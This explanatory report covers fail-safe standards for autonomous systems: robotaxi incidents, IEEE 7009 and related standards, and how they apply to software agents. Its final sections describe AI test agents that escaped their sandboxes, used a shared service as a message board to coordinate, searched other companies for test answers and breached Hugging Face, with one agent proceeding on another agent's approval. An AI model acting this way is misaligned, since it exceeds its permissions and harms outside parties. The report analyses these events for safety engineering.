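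One study tested a monitor with YOLOv4, a widely used image-recognition network, in the CARLA driving simulator. The rule was that anything classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead must be detected with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The study ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary runs. It used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network needed.

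In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised the alarm because the pedestrian had been nearby and disappeared from the network's tracking without leaving the area.

These results are encouraging, but the test included only 31 failures, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run is comparable to one street crossing, a robot that crosses 30 streets a day could stop needlessly about once a day. The test also measured only whether the monitor detected a problem, not whether a car would then have stopped safely.

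Another problem is that the researchers logged a failure whenever the network's output broke the safety rule, the same rule the monitor checks. A high detection rate is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about dangerous mistakes that fall outside the rule.

The two missed failures were mistakes of this kind. The network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule, which covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. This works in a simulator, where the pedestrians' locations are known, but a monitor on a real street would need another source of information, such as a heat sensor.

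The same limit applies to anyone the network never detects. A monitor that relies on the network's labels inherits the network's errors, even though the monitor's code is independent. *Safe Halt* avoids this weakness by giving its emergency system a separate obstacle detector, which requires more hardware.

### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

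Cruise's filing includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. After a collision of this kind, the car could either make an emergency stop or perform a less drastic manoeuvre that took it to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The system wrongly located her at the side of the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pull-over manoeuvre. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map, the system didn't accept the spot as a stopping place.

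The robotaxi had therefore stopped, then moved again to look for a better minimal risk condition. Every part worked, but the specified response was wrong for the situation. The definitions from Stolte and colleagues don't really cover this case, because they assume that the designers have specified the system adequately and allowed for the limits of its technology.

The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging, but the car stopped because of a mechanism meant for something else. Her body held back one of the wheels, and the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent study by a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer (Koopman, 2024).

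Koopman argues that the car should have known where every vulnerable person was, including anyone underneath it, before it moved again, and that it should have waited for its remote assistants, who connected within five seconds but after it had started moving. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic had pushed the designers to favour clearing the road quickly.

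It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. Koopman concludes that an immediate response to her presence in the lane would have prevented the collision. But she landed in the lane at almost exactly the 0.78-second mark, so the robotaxi would have had no time to detect her and decide to brake. It had a better opportunity 2.9 seconds before the impact, when the first car hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, but its software did not account for a collision between a car and a pedestrian. Exponent says the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted then, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings.

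The company's response also failed. Remote assistants saw the collision almost at once, but Cruise first classified it as minor. A message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath reached the wider incident team only at 3:45 the next morning. In meetings later that day, staff relied on a video to show state and federal vehicle regulators the dragging and didn't mention it themselves. Connection problems may have kept the regulators from seeing it. Lawyers hired by Cruise found no evidence of intentional deception, but they did not interview the regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

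### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is Waymo's own account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask for a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo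 doesn't report how many cars got stuck or for how long, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings.

Requesting help is a sensible fallback when a single car can't resolve a situation, but the power cut was a common cause that triggered the same fallback across the fleet. Suppose one operator looks after 20 delivery robots and each check takes 30 seconds. If every robot requests help once an hour, the operator has ten minutes of work per hour. In a power cut, each robot might need a check after every five minutes of driving. The operator would need ten minutes to check all 20, so each robot would drive for five minutes and then stand at a junction for five.

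A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so a company might have to free certain cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. A fleet operator needs a person or software to monitor the whole jam.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the queue, but cars will also cross more junctions without a check. Waymo did not say in its statement how often a check had corrected a car's plan, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether a shorter queue justifies fewer checks.

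The Cruise car should have waited for a person before it moved, while many of the Waymo cars that stopped could probably have continued. One general preference for stopping or for clearing the road can't fix both problems. After a collision, the car may not detect a person trapped underneath it, and finding out is worth a few minutes of blocked traffic. At a junction where the traffic lights are out but the view is clear, waiting has less benefit, and it causes more disruption as more cars wait.

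Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the backlog. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. A test of that would have to include the whole fleet, the remote staff and probably the phone network, since an earthquake could cut the cars off from the people they ask for help.

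## What does IEEE 7009 ask of a designer, and how do other safety standards differ?

The older safety standards deal mainly with broken parts and faulty code, so a designer can follow one of them and still produce a car that meets its specification but hurts someone. Neither the Cruise collision nor the San Francisco backlog began with a broken part. IEEE 7009 is intended to cover a wider range of failures, in every kind of autonomous system.

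### What IEEE 7009 covers

IEEE's two-sentence scope for IEEE 7009 does not limit the type of machine. It covers surgical robots, farm drones and pavement delivery robots, and the fail-safe mechanisms in each should be "robust, transparent, and accountable".

IEEE's public descriptions don't list the individual requirements, the documents a designer must produce or the evidence that supports a claim of conformity, so a designer needs the text of the standard. A buyer who sees such a claim can reasonably ask the maker for a list of the requirements and the evidence for meeting each one.

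IEEE's public library record indexes IEEE 7009 under terms such as "anomalous behavior", "hazardous situations", "unacceptable risk", "residual risk" and "regulatory context". Index terms show only which subjects come up, but these suggest that the standard is concerned with what a machine does as well as with which part has failed. Engineers ordinarily call behaviour anomalous when it departs from what the designers expected, even if nothing has broken.

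*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written by people who worked on the draft, takes the same broad view. It traces failures to the stresses of the operating environment, component wear and the system's inadequate model of its surroundings. The Cruise car's model was inadequate when it located the pedestrian beside the car instead of underneath it. The paper illustrates the work with use cases from one heavily regulated sector and one lightly regulated sector, so the group evidently wanted the standard to work in both. It describes the draft as it stood in 2021, more than two years before the vote, so the final text may differ.

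Someone has to decide what counts as "unacceptable risk". According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology, ISO and IEC's shared guide on safety defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The automotive standard ISO 26262 refers to "unreasonable risk", which it ties to the moral concepts of society. None of these phrases specifies a numerical limit that a designer could use.

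One possible method is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this British principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Wallace lists "ALARP" among the terms the IEEE 7009 group used to search for literature, so the group looked for work on the idea, but this doesn't show that the standard requires it.

### The missing scale

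In the 2017 authorisation form, which StandICT.eu hosts, IEEE promised to grade systems on a scale from weak to strong and to provide instructions for improving a system that did badly. The scope of the published standard includes neither.

The old wording still circulates. In January 2025, six months after publication, the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, listed the publication date alongside the 2017 scope. The entry's copyright line reads "IEEE 2022", which suggests that the promise was still official that year and disappeared late in the project.

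IEEE's summary doesn't explain the change, but such a scale would have been hard to build. Suppose robot A stops within a second after 99% of sensor faults, wherever it is, while robot B reaches the kerb after 90% of them and keeps rolling after the other 10%. A is clearly better on a quiet campus path, but B might be better on a fast road, where a stationary robot is itself a danger. A single grade would have to assume particular traffic, particular faults and a value for each outcome, and those assumptions would have to suit surgical robots too. Shared benchmarks are also scarce, a shortage that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 workshop report, lists among the field's open problems.

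The 2017 form also described failing safely more narrowly than the published scope does. It described the danger as systems that "remain operational" after a malfunction, and promised clear criteria for terminating compromised operations. Stopping would be enough for a bench saw, but an aircraft or a car in a tunnel has to keep operating for a while to be safe. The published scope refers only to "effective fail-safe mechanisms", which can include either stopping or continuing to operate.

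### Interventions during operation

A design standard applies mostly before a machine goes into service, but IEEE's companion project P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, concerns what happens afterwards. It describes capabilities that would provide a basis for intervening when a system in operation behaves anomalously. These capabilities are meant to form part of a safety management system, an organisation's routine for finding, reporting and correcting dangers, which airlines have used for years.

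Waymo's decision to pause its service during the power cut was an intervention of this kind. The Cruise assistants' connection to the car after the collision was another, but it came too late to stop the car from moving. The scope does not specify whether a person, a monitoring program or the machine itself should intervene. That choice greatly affects the design, because a person needs a working connection and time to understand the situation, while an automatic intervention can repeat the original mistake.

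The group's reading for the project also suggests an interest in learning from accidents. According to Wallace, its search terms include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident". The *7009X Evidence Base* assigns the companion project a set of draft World Health Organization guidelines on reporting adverse events in health care. In both hospitals and delivery fleets, the person who notices something odd often can't fix it.

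### A pedestrian the car doesn't detect

A single hazard can illustrate how IEEE 7009 differs from other safety standards. Suppose a driverless car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h in the rain. A woman holding a large umbrella steps onto the road, and the car doesn't brake.

The camera may have frozen, so that the car keeps receiving an old picture of an empty road. Or the camera and every chip may be working, but the neural network doesn't recognise her because it learned from too few pictures of people under umbrellas. (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives people carrying umbrellas as an example of what training data may underrepresent.) Different standards apply to these two failures, although the woman is in equal danger either way.

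### If the camera has frozen

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It applies to individual safety functions, such as "brake when something is in the way". The designer works out how much risk the function has to remove and gives it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level comes with a target range for dangerous failures:

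| Level | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The right-hand column suits something like a pressure relief system in a chemical plant. A vehicle's brakes belong in the middle column.

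Weaknesses shared between channels can change which SIL target a design meets. If the delivery robot's two braking channels failed independently, its failure rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within SIL 3. With a common cause behind 5% of the failures, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the same hardware meets only SIL 1.

Meeting the target failure rate is not enough to claim a safety integrity level (SIL). Failure rates describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random, whereas a software bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore deals with bugs through development methods, which become stricter as the SIL rises. Combining failure-rate targets with these methods is an example of what Jenihhin and colleagues call a mix of quantitative and qualitative requirements. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using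 AI to correct faults in functions above SIL 1.

ISO 26262 began as an adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note. It has its own levels, which run from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineer rates each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are probably fatal or that the victim may not survive.
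- **Exposure**, from E1 for situations that hardly ever occur to E4 for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
- **Controllability**, from C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm to C3 if fewer than 90% could.

The standard gives the result in a table, but engineers often remember it as the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

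For the woman with the umbrella, severity is 3, and in a busy town exposure is 4. If the car has an attentive driver who can easily brake, controllability might be 1, which gives a total of 8, or level B. Without a driver, controllability rises to 3 and the total to 10, so the same braking function needs level D. Random hardware failures that defeat it must be rarer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the software needs the strictest development methods in the standard.

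ISO 26262 also requires designers to work out time limits for detecting and responding to faults. If the woman is 30 metres away when the camera freezes, and the car needs 21.6 metres to react and stop, 8.4 metres are left over. At 50 km/h the car covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, so it has to detect the frozen picture and switch to another sensor within that time. Checking the camera once a second would be too slow.

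### If nothing has broken

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that this assumes a car will be safe if it perfectly implements its design. That assumption was reasonable for an airbag, when the driver handled everything else, but it is much less reasonable for a system that must recognise people in the rain. In the umbrella version of the accident, ISO 26262 would not easily identify a defect in the network, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

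The same paper also objects that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks of separate hazards. A car with 100 hazards, each with a risk just under 10⁻⁸ per hour, would pass on each hazard individually but could have a total risk close to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the first objection. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because the function isn't good enough or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The designer looks for triggering conditions, such as rain, low sun or an umbrella that hides a person's head and shoulders. Scenarios fall into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The designer aims to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and to find as many of the unknown ones as possible.

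If testers find the umbrella problem, the maker could add radar, collect more training pictures or lower the car's speed in the rain. The maker then has to show that the remaining risk meets a criterion it set beforehand, such as the car missing fewer than one pedestrian in a million.

Testing for such rare events takes a lot of driving. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of meeting *n* pedestrians without missing any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The maker therefore needs about three million encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. A test fleet that meets 30,000 pedestrians a day would take 100 days to reach that number.

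Even that result is weak evidence about pedestrians with umbrellas. If one pedestrian in 500 carries one, the three million encounters include 6,000 umbrellas. With no misses among those 6,000, we can conclude only that the car misses fewer than about one umbrella carrier in 2,000. A maker that knows about the problem can test umbrellas directly, which costs much less than waiting for them to turn up, but a very good average can hide a problem that nobody has thought of.

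### Components that learn from data

The training pictures are part of the cause in the umbrella case, and older safety standards offer little guidance on training data. Two newer documents offer more. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered TR 5469, is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. For the car, these could be a neural network that triggers the emergency brake, a conventional radar brake that guards against the network's mistakes, and an AI program that helps engineers develop the radar brake.

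A conventional guard is often the easiest to justify because engineers can analyse it with established methods. TR 5469 also sorts AI techniques by whether existing functional safety standards are enough, are enough with extra measures, or can't be satisfied at all. Existing standards alone are unlikely to be enough for a large network that recognises pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to road vehicles. As a PAS, it is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. The designer derives the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and treats the data sets as engineering products with their own requirements. In the umbrella case, one data requirement might be a minimum number of pictures of partly hidden people in the rain, with a separate set held back for testing. The maker also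 has to argue that the trained network meets its safety requirements, and to monitor it in service.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, criticised car standards for lagging behind general AI standards in their coverage of data and the whole life of a system. That criticism has lost some of its force because ISO/PAS 8800, published a month later, covers both.

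The survey also notes that retraining a network changes its internal weights, so earlier proofs or tests no longer hold. This applies to every document here. If the maker retrains on day 60 of its 100-day test to fix a problem with umbrellas, the count should strictly start again. In practice, a company would probably rerun its stored test scenarios and argue that a full restart is unnecessary. According to the survey, it is doubtful that such complex systems can be formally proved safe. It recommends continuously checking whether the data a car encounters on the road still resembles its training and test data, so that an unusual number of umbrellas would itself be a warning.

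### Arguing for the whole car

By this stage, the maker has failure rates for the brakes, test results for the network and records of the training data. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the maker to combine these into a safety case. The standard covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision, and focuses on road vehicles. Its lead author was Koopman, whose study of the Cruise crash appears above.

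A small part of the safety case could begin with the claim that the car detects pedestrians well enough to avoid unreasonable risk. The argument might be that a camera and a radar each detect most pedestrians, that they rarely miss the same one, and that the car slows down when they disagree. Test results would support each step. An assessor would then look for gaps. For example, heavy rain might weaken both sensors at once, so the maker could not treat their misses as independent.

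UL 4600 lists many topics that the safety case must either cover or give a reason for leaving out. It doesn't prescribe a particular test, a minimum number of kilometres or an acceptable accident rate. This flexibility suits new technology, and the lists make it harder to overlook a familiar hazard. However, two makers can choose different levels of acceptable risk and both produce a complete case. A skilled writer can also make thin evidence look convincing, so the assessment relies heavily on the assessor's independence and persistence.

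The safety case also continues after launch. The maker chooses indicators that would show a claim is false, such as how often the car first detects a pedestrian who is less than 20 metres away. If the figure rises, the maker has to revisit the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Where IEEE 7009 fits

IEEE 7009 covers what the car does once something has gone wrong. It overlaps with ISO 26262 on the frozen camera, since both lead the designer to detect the fault and move the car to a safe state. The umbrella case is harder because no fail-safe mechanism can respond to a miss that the car doesn't detect. It still counts as a failure under Farrell and colleagues' account, because the car has an inadequate model of its surroundings. The designer needs an independent sign of trouble, such as a radar echo where the network reports an empty road, and a response that is safe even if the echo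 turns out to be a drain cover.

| Document | Kind of problem | What the designer produces | The pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Failures in electronic safety functions | An integrity level and proof of meeting it | How rarely the emergency brake fails |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in cars | A level from severity, exposure and controllability | Level D once there is no driver |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but not well enough | Triggering conditions, acceptance criteria and test results | Rain and umbrellas as known hazards |
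| ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 | AI components | Requirements for the network and its data (PAS 8800); TR 5469 only informs | Enough training pictures of partly hidden people |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case | An argument that all of this is enough |
| IEEE 7009 | Failures of any autonomous system | A fail-safe design | What the car does when its sensors disagree |

A maker of driverless cars would normally use several of these standards together. IEEE 7009 probably adds least for such a company, because the car industry already has detailed standards covering most of the same topics. It is more useful to makers of pavement delivery robots. ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles in series production, and its controllability ratings assume traffic and drivers, so they are poorly suited to a machine that moves at walking pace among pedestrians.

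### Is a standard for every sector too general to check?

A requirement is easy to check if two competent assessors would usually reach the same answer. They would usually agree on whether a machine meets "The robot shall stop within two metres", but not on whether it meets an invented requirement such as "The system shall respond appropriately to anomalous behaviour". A standard that covers both lawnmowers and surgical robots can't set one stopping distance for all of them, so a sceptic could expect many of its requirements to be as vague as the second, leaving each maker to decide what words like "appropriately" mean.

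MYBOTSHOP's *Pertinent Standard*, a project page from a company that sells robots, supports this worry. It describes applying the draft of IEEE 7009 to shop robots in a simulator, which should stop, take another route or move to a safe zone when a sensor fails. The page doesn't cite any requirements or give test results, and almost any sensible safety programme would fit its description. It also recommends that robots recover from failures on their own, which can be dangerous if the fault comes and goes, like the wet connector in the delivery robot. One vendor's web page is weak evidence about the standard, but it shows that a company can associate itself with a standard while giving very little detail.

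A general standard can still be checkable. IEC 61508 applies to chemical plants, lifts and machine tools, and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour means the same in all of them. The scale from weak to strong might have given fail-safe design a similar common measure, so its disappearance is a loss for anyone who wants to compare two products.

A general document can still set out steps that an assessor can check, even without a common scale. The University of York's cross-industry guidance on assuring autonomous systems divides the work into numbered activities. In one, developers define and validate a strategy for minimising risk when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. In the next, they demonstrate that the system satisfies this strategy. An assessor can easily check that the strategy and the demonstration exist, but still needs expert judgement to decide whether they are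 good, as with a safety case under UL 4600.

The main argument for a general standard is that some sectors have nothing better. Fisher and colleagues found domains with considerable scope for autonomy but limited regulation, and observed that most existing standards barely address autonomy, if at all. In the more recent workshop report, one group of participants scored its case studies, which ranged from nuclear inspection to robots in the home, from 0 to 5 on several characteristics. All of the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, but their scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. The group called its scores subjective, but regulation is unlikely to follow risk closely in such a new field.

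These sources are not entirely independent, since Fisher, Farrell and Luckcuck all co-wrote the working group's paper on IEEE 7009, and Farrell and Luckcuck also helped to organise the workshop. Still, the gap they describe is real for the delivery robot. Without a general standard, its maker would rely on its own rules or borrow from standards for other machines. Such a standard at least gives the maker, its customers and the city council the same starting point. But it helps only if someone uses it, and Fisher and colleagues warn that regulators never use many existing standards.

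Another IEEE project, P2817, a guide to verifying autonomous systems, may also help with checking. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reported in June that the draft was nearing completion after six years. The draft covers recommended practices and unsolved problems for people involved at any stage of a system's life.

For now, a delivery company that wants a meaningful check on its fail-safe design has to set its own numerical limits. It could specify that the robot must detect a frozen sensor within a tenth of a second, stop within two metres, and stay stopped until a technician releases it. The company should agree these figures with an independent assessor before testing starts, because once it has seen the results it can choose figures that the robot already meets.

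## Can fail-safe standards be applied to software agents?

A delivery robot can usually wait safely at the kerb until a technician arrives, but a software agent has no obvious equivalent safe state. A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling online services. The published scope of IEEE 7009 doesn't exclude such agents, but fail-safe engineering developed around physical machines.

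### Why stopping may not be safe

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record, the agent copies it to the new database and then deletes the original. After 6,000 records, someone notices garbled postcodes and shuts the agent down.

Neither database is now complete. The billing program still reads the old one, so it will miss 6,000 customers. If the agent stopped after copying a record but before deleting the original, that customer is in both databases and may get two bills. Sales staff keep changing addresses in whichever database they have open, so the errors increase while the agent is off.

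The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. If a software agent stops partway through moving a set of records, the state is therefore unsafe until someone knows which records have moved, even if a later check finds them all. This is stricter than the usual engineering test of whether the risk is acceptable.

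### Designing a place to stop

The simplest remedy is to make the steps reversible. The agent copies all 10,000 records without deleting anything, compares the two databases and only then switches the billing program over. The company can stop the agent at any time before the switch and discard the copies. This requires extra storage and a way to carry over any changes staff make during the copying.

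If the agent has to delete records as it goes, it can use transactions. A transaction is a group of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all, without showing other programs the half-finished work. If each transaction deletes a batch of 100 records, a stop interrupts at most one batch, which the database then cancels. This is harder across two databases, because both must complete the batch or both must cancel it.

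Some steps can't be undone, such as deleting the last copy of a record or emailing a customer. The agent can ask a person to confirm these, but it is better to ask once, before the final deletion, and show the record counts from both databases with a sample of any mismatches. Answering 10,000 separate requests at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, and the person would probably approve them without reading after the first few hundred.

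Expiring permissions limit what a forgotten or misdirected agent can do. For example, a company could give an agent a credential that covers only two databases and expires after two hours. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that some people who deploy short-lived agents do not realise that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too. But a credential that expires in the middle of a batch can cause the problem it was meant to prevent, so the databases must be able to finish or cancel the batch without the agent.

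Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the data. A company that restores last night's backup loses today's orders, and it can't recall emails that customers have already read. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that an agent's errors can accumulate from one step to the next. An agent that misreads the postcode format early on may make the same wrong correction to thousands of later records, so checking its work early is more useful than having a good backup.

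The last option is to hand over to a person. ISO/IEC divide a handover into two steps, in which one controller releases the points at which someone can control the system and another takes them over. If the agent releases them before anyone has taken over, nobody is in charge. The person also needs a list of what the agent has done and enough time to read it. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking live systems, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. For the database move, finishing the current batch might be safer than stopping instantly, unless the agent is deleting the wrong database.

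### What TS 8200 requires of control

In ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability means that a person or another external agent can intervene in how an AI system works. ISO 26262 uses the same word for a driver's chance of avoiding harm. TS 8200 requires the system to show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. If the record agent reads new instructions only between commands, it arguably fails the second requirement for the whole of a 20-minute command.

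Under this definition, control of an AI system comes from a system outside it. A permission server that can cut the agent off might therefore make it controllable, but telling the agent to "stop if anything looks wrong" does not. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly describes a conventional guard around an AI component.

The cost of control includes its side effects, so it would include the 6,000 bills missed by shutting the agent down. TS 8200 also recommends that designers choose states that qualified people can observe, that last long enough to test, and that operators can reach through defined operations. "Between batches" could meet that description, unlike "somewhere in the middle". The document is mainly guidance, but it also contains requirements, controllability levels and methods for testing control.

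### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. They got out of the sandboxes, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face.

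*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a break-in that agents coordinated over several days. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents' sandboxes relied on a shared internal service, which the agents turned into a message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents used the board, all in separate sandboxes.

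The test also gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

People had several chances to intervene. One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked some of the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for this test.

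Shutting down the models also took time. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since separated its sandboxes more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It is training models to report a broken task, ask for help or stop safely, and has clarified who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That delay is like a vehicle's stopping distance, since the record agent, at 100 records a minute, would move another 3,000 in that time.

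OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This probably overstates how well they would detect a new incident, because the company has improved its monitoring with this one in mind. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its products could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. The incident therefore proves that a capable agent can carry out such an attack, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a customer's agent would.

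### Four assumptions that weaken

A driverless car has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions it is built for. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 emphasises defining this domain, detecting when the car has left it and then falling back safely. The record agent's domain is a list of permissions, which is easier to specify than weather conditions, but a single overlooked password or shared service can extend it to the whole internet.

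It is also harder to list every hazard for a software agent than for a car. An engineer can work through what happens when a car steers, brakes or accelerates at the wrong moment, but an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody has tried. Few engineers would have listed agents leaving each other notes as a hazard of the service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared.

Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a common cause can make them fail together. Agents that communicate create a further problem, because one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others. Suppose two barriers stand between 1,200 agents and the internet, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through either barrier. If the agents work alone, the chance that at least one gets through both is about:

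1,200 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.12%

If the first agent through each barrier tells the rest how to do it, all 1,200 can try the second barrier:

(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)² = 49%

The figures are invented, and real copies would often try the same things, but the example shows how sharing information can undo most of the benefit of a second barrier.

The fail-safe assumption that changes most for software agents is that a system doesn't work against its own limits. A brake pad can wear out, but it can't search for a way around the emergency stop. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. OpenAI similarly concluded that no single control is fully robust and that each aim needs several independent ones.

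Confirmation steps are vulnerable too. One agent in the July incident paused because attacking an outside company seemed unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. A separate system therefore has to check who is confirming. Other agents declined to take part, so copies of a model don't always fail together, but a designer can't rely on any of them to refuse.

### What the US standards institute has produced

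NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February. Under it, NIST supports industry-led standards with voluntary guidelines, encourages open protocols for agents, and researches security and identity. Two pieces of guidance on agents followed in October. Both use the term "super intelligence" for AI because the president ordered federal agencies to do so in September.

The first is the set of ten practices that NIST published with the two security agencies on 16 October, mainly for developers who train and test highly capable agents. It introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If the record agent worked around a block on deleting backups, that could be a control incident. A failed attempt to get around the block might be a near-miss, which the practices also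 cover.

If an attacker hides an instruction in a customer record and an agent follows it by deleting the company's backups, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the deletion as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a fail-safe design has to handle both instructed and uninstructed deletions, because the company loses its backups in either case.

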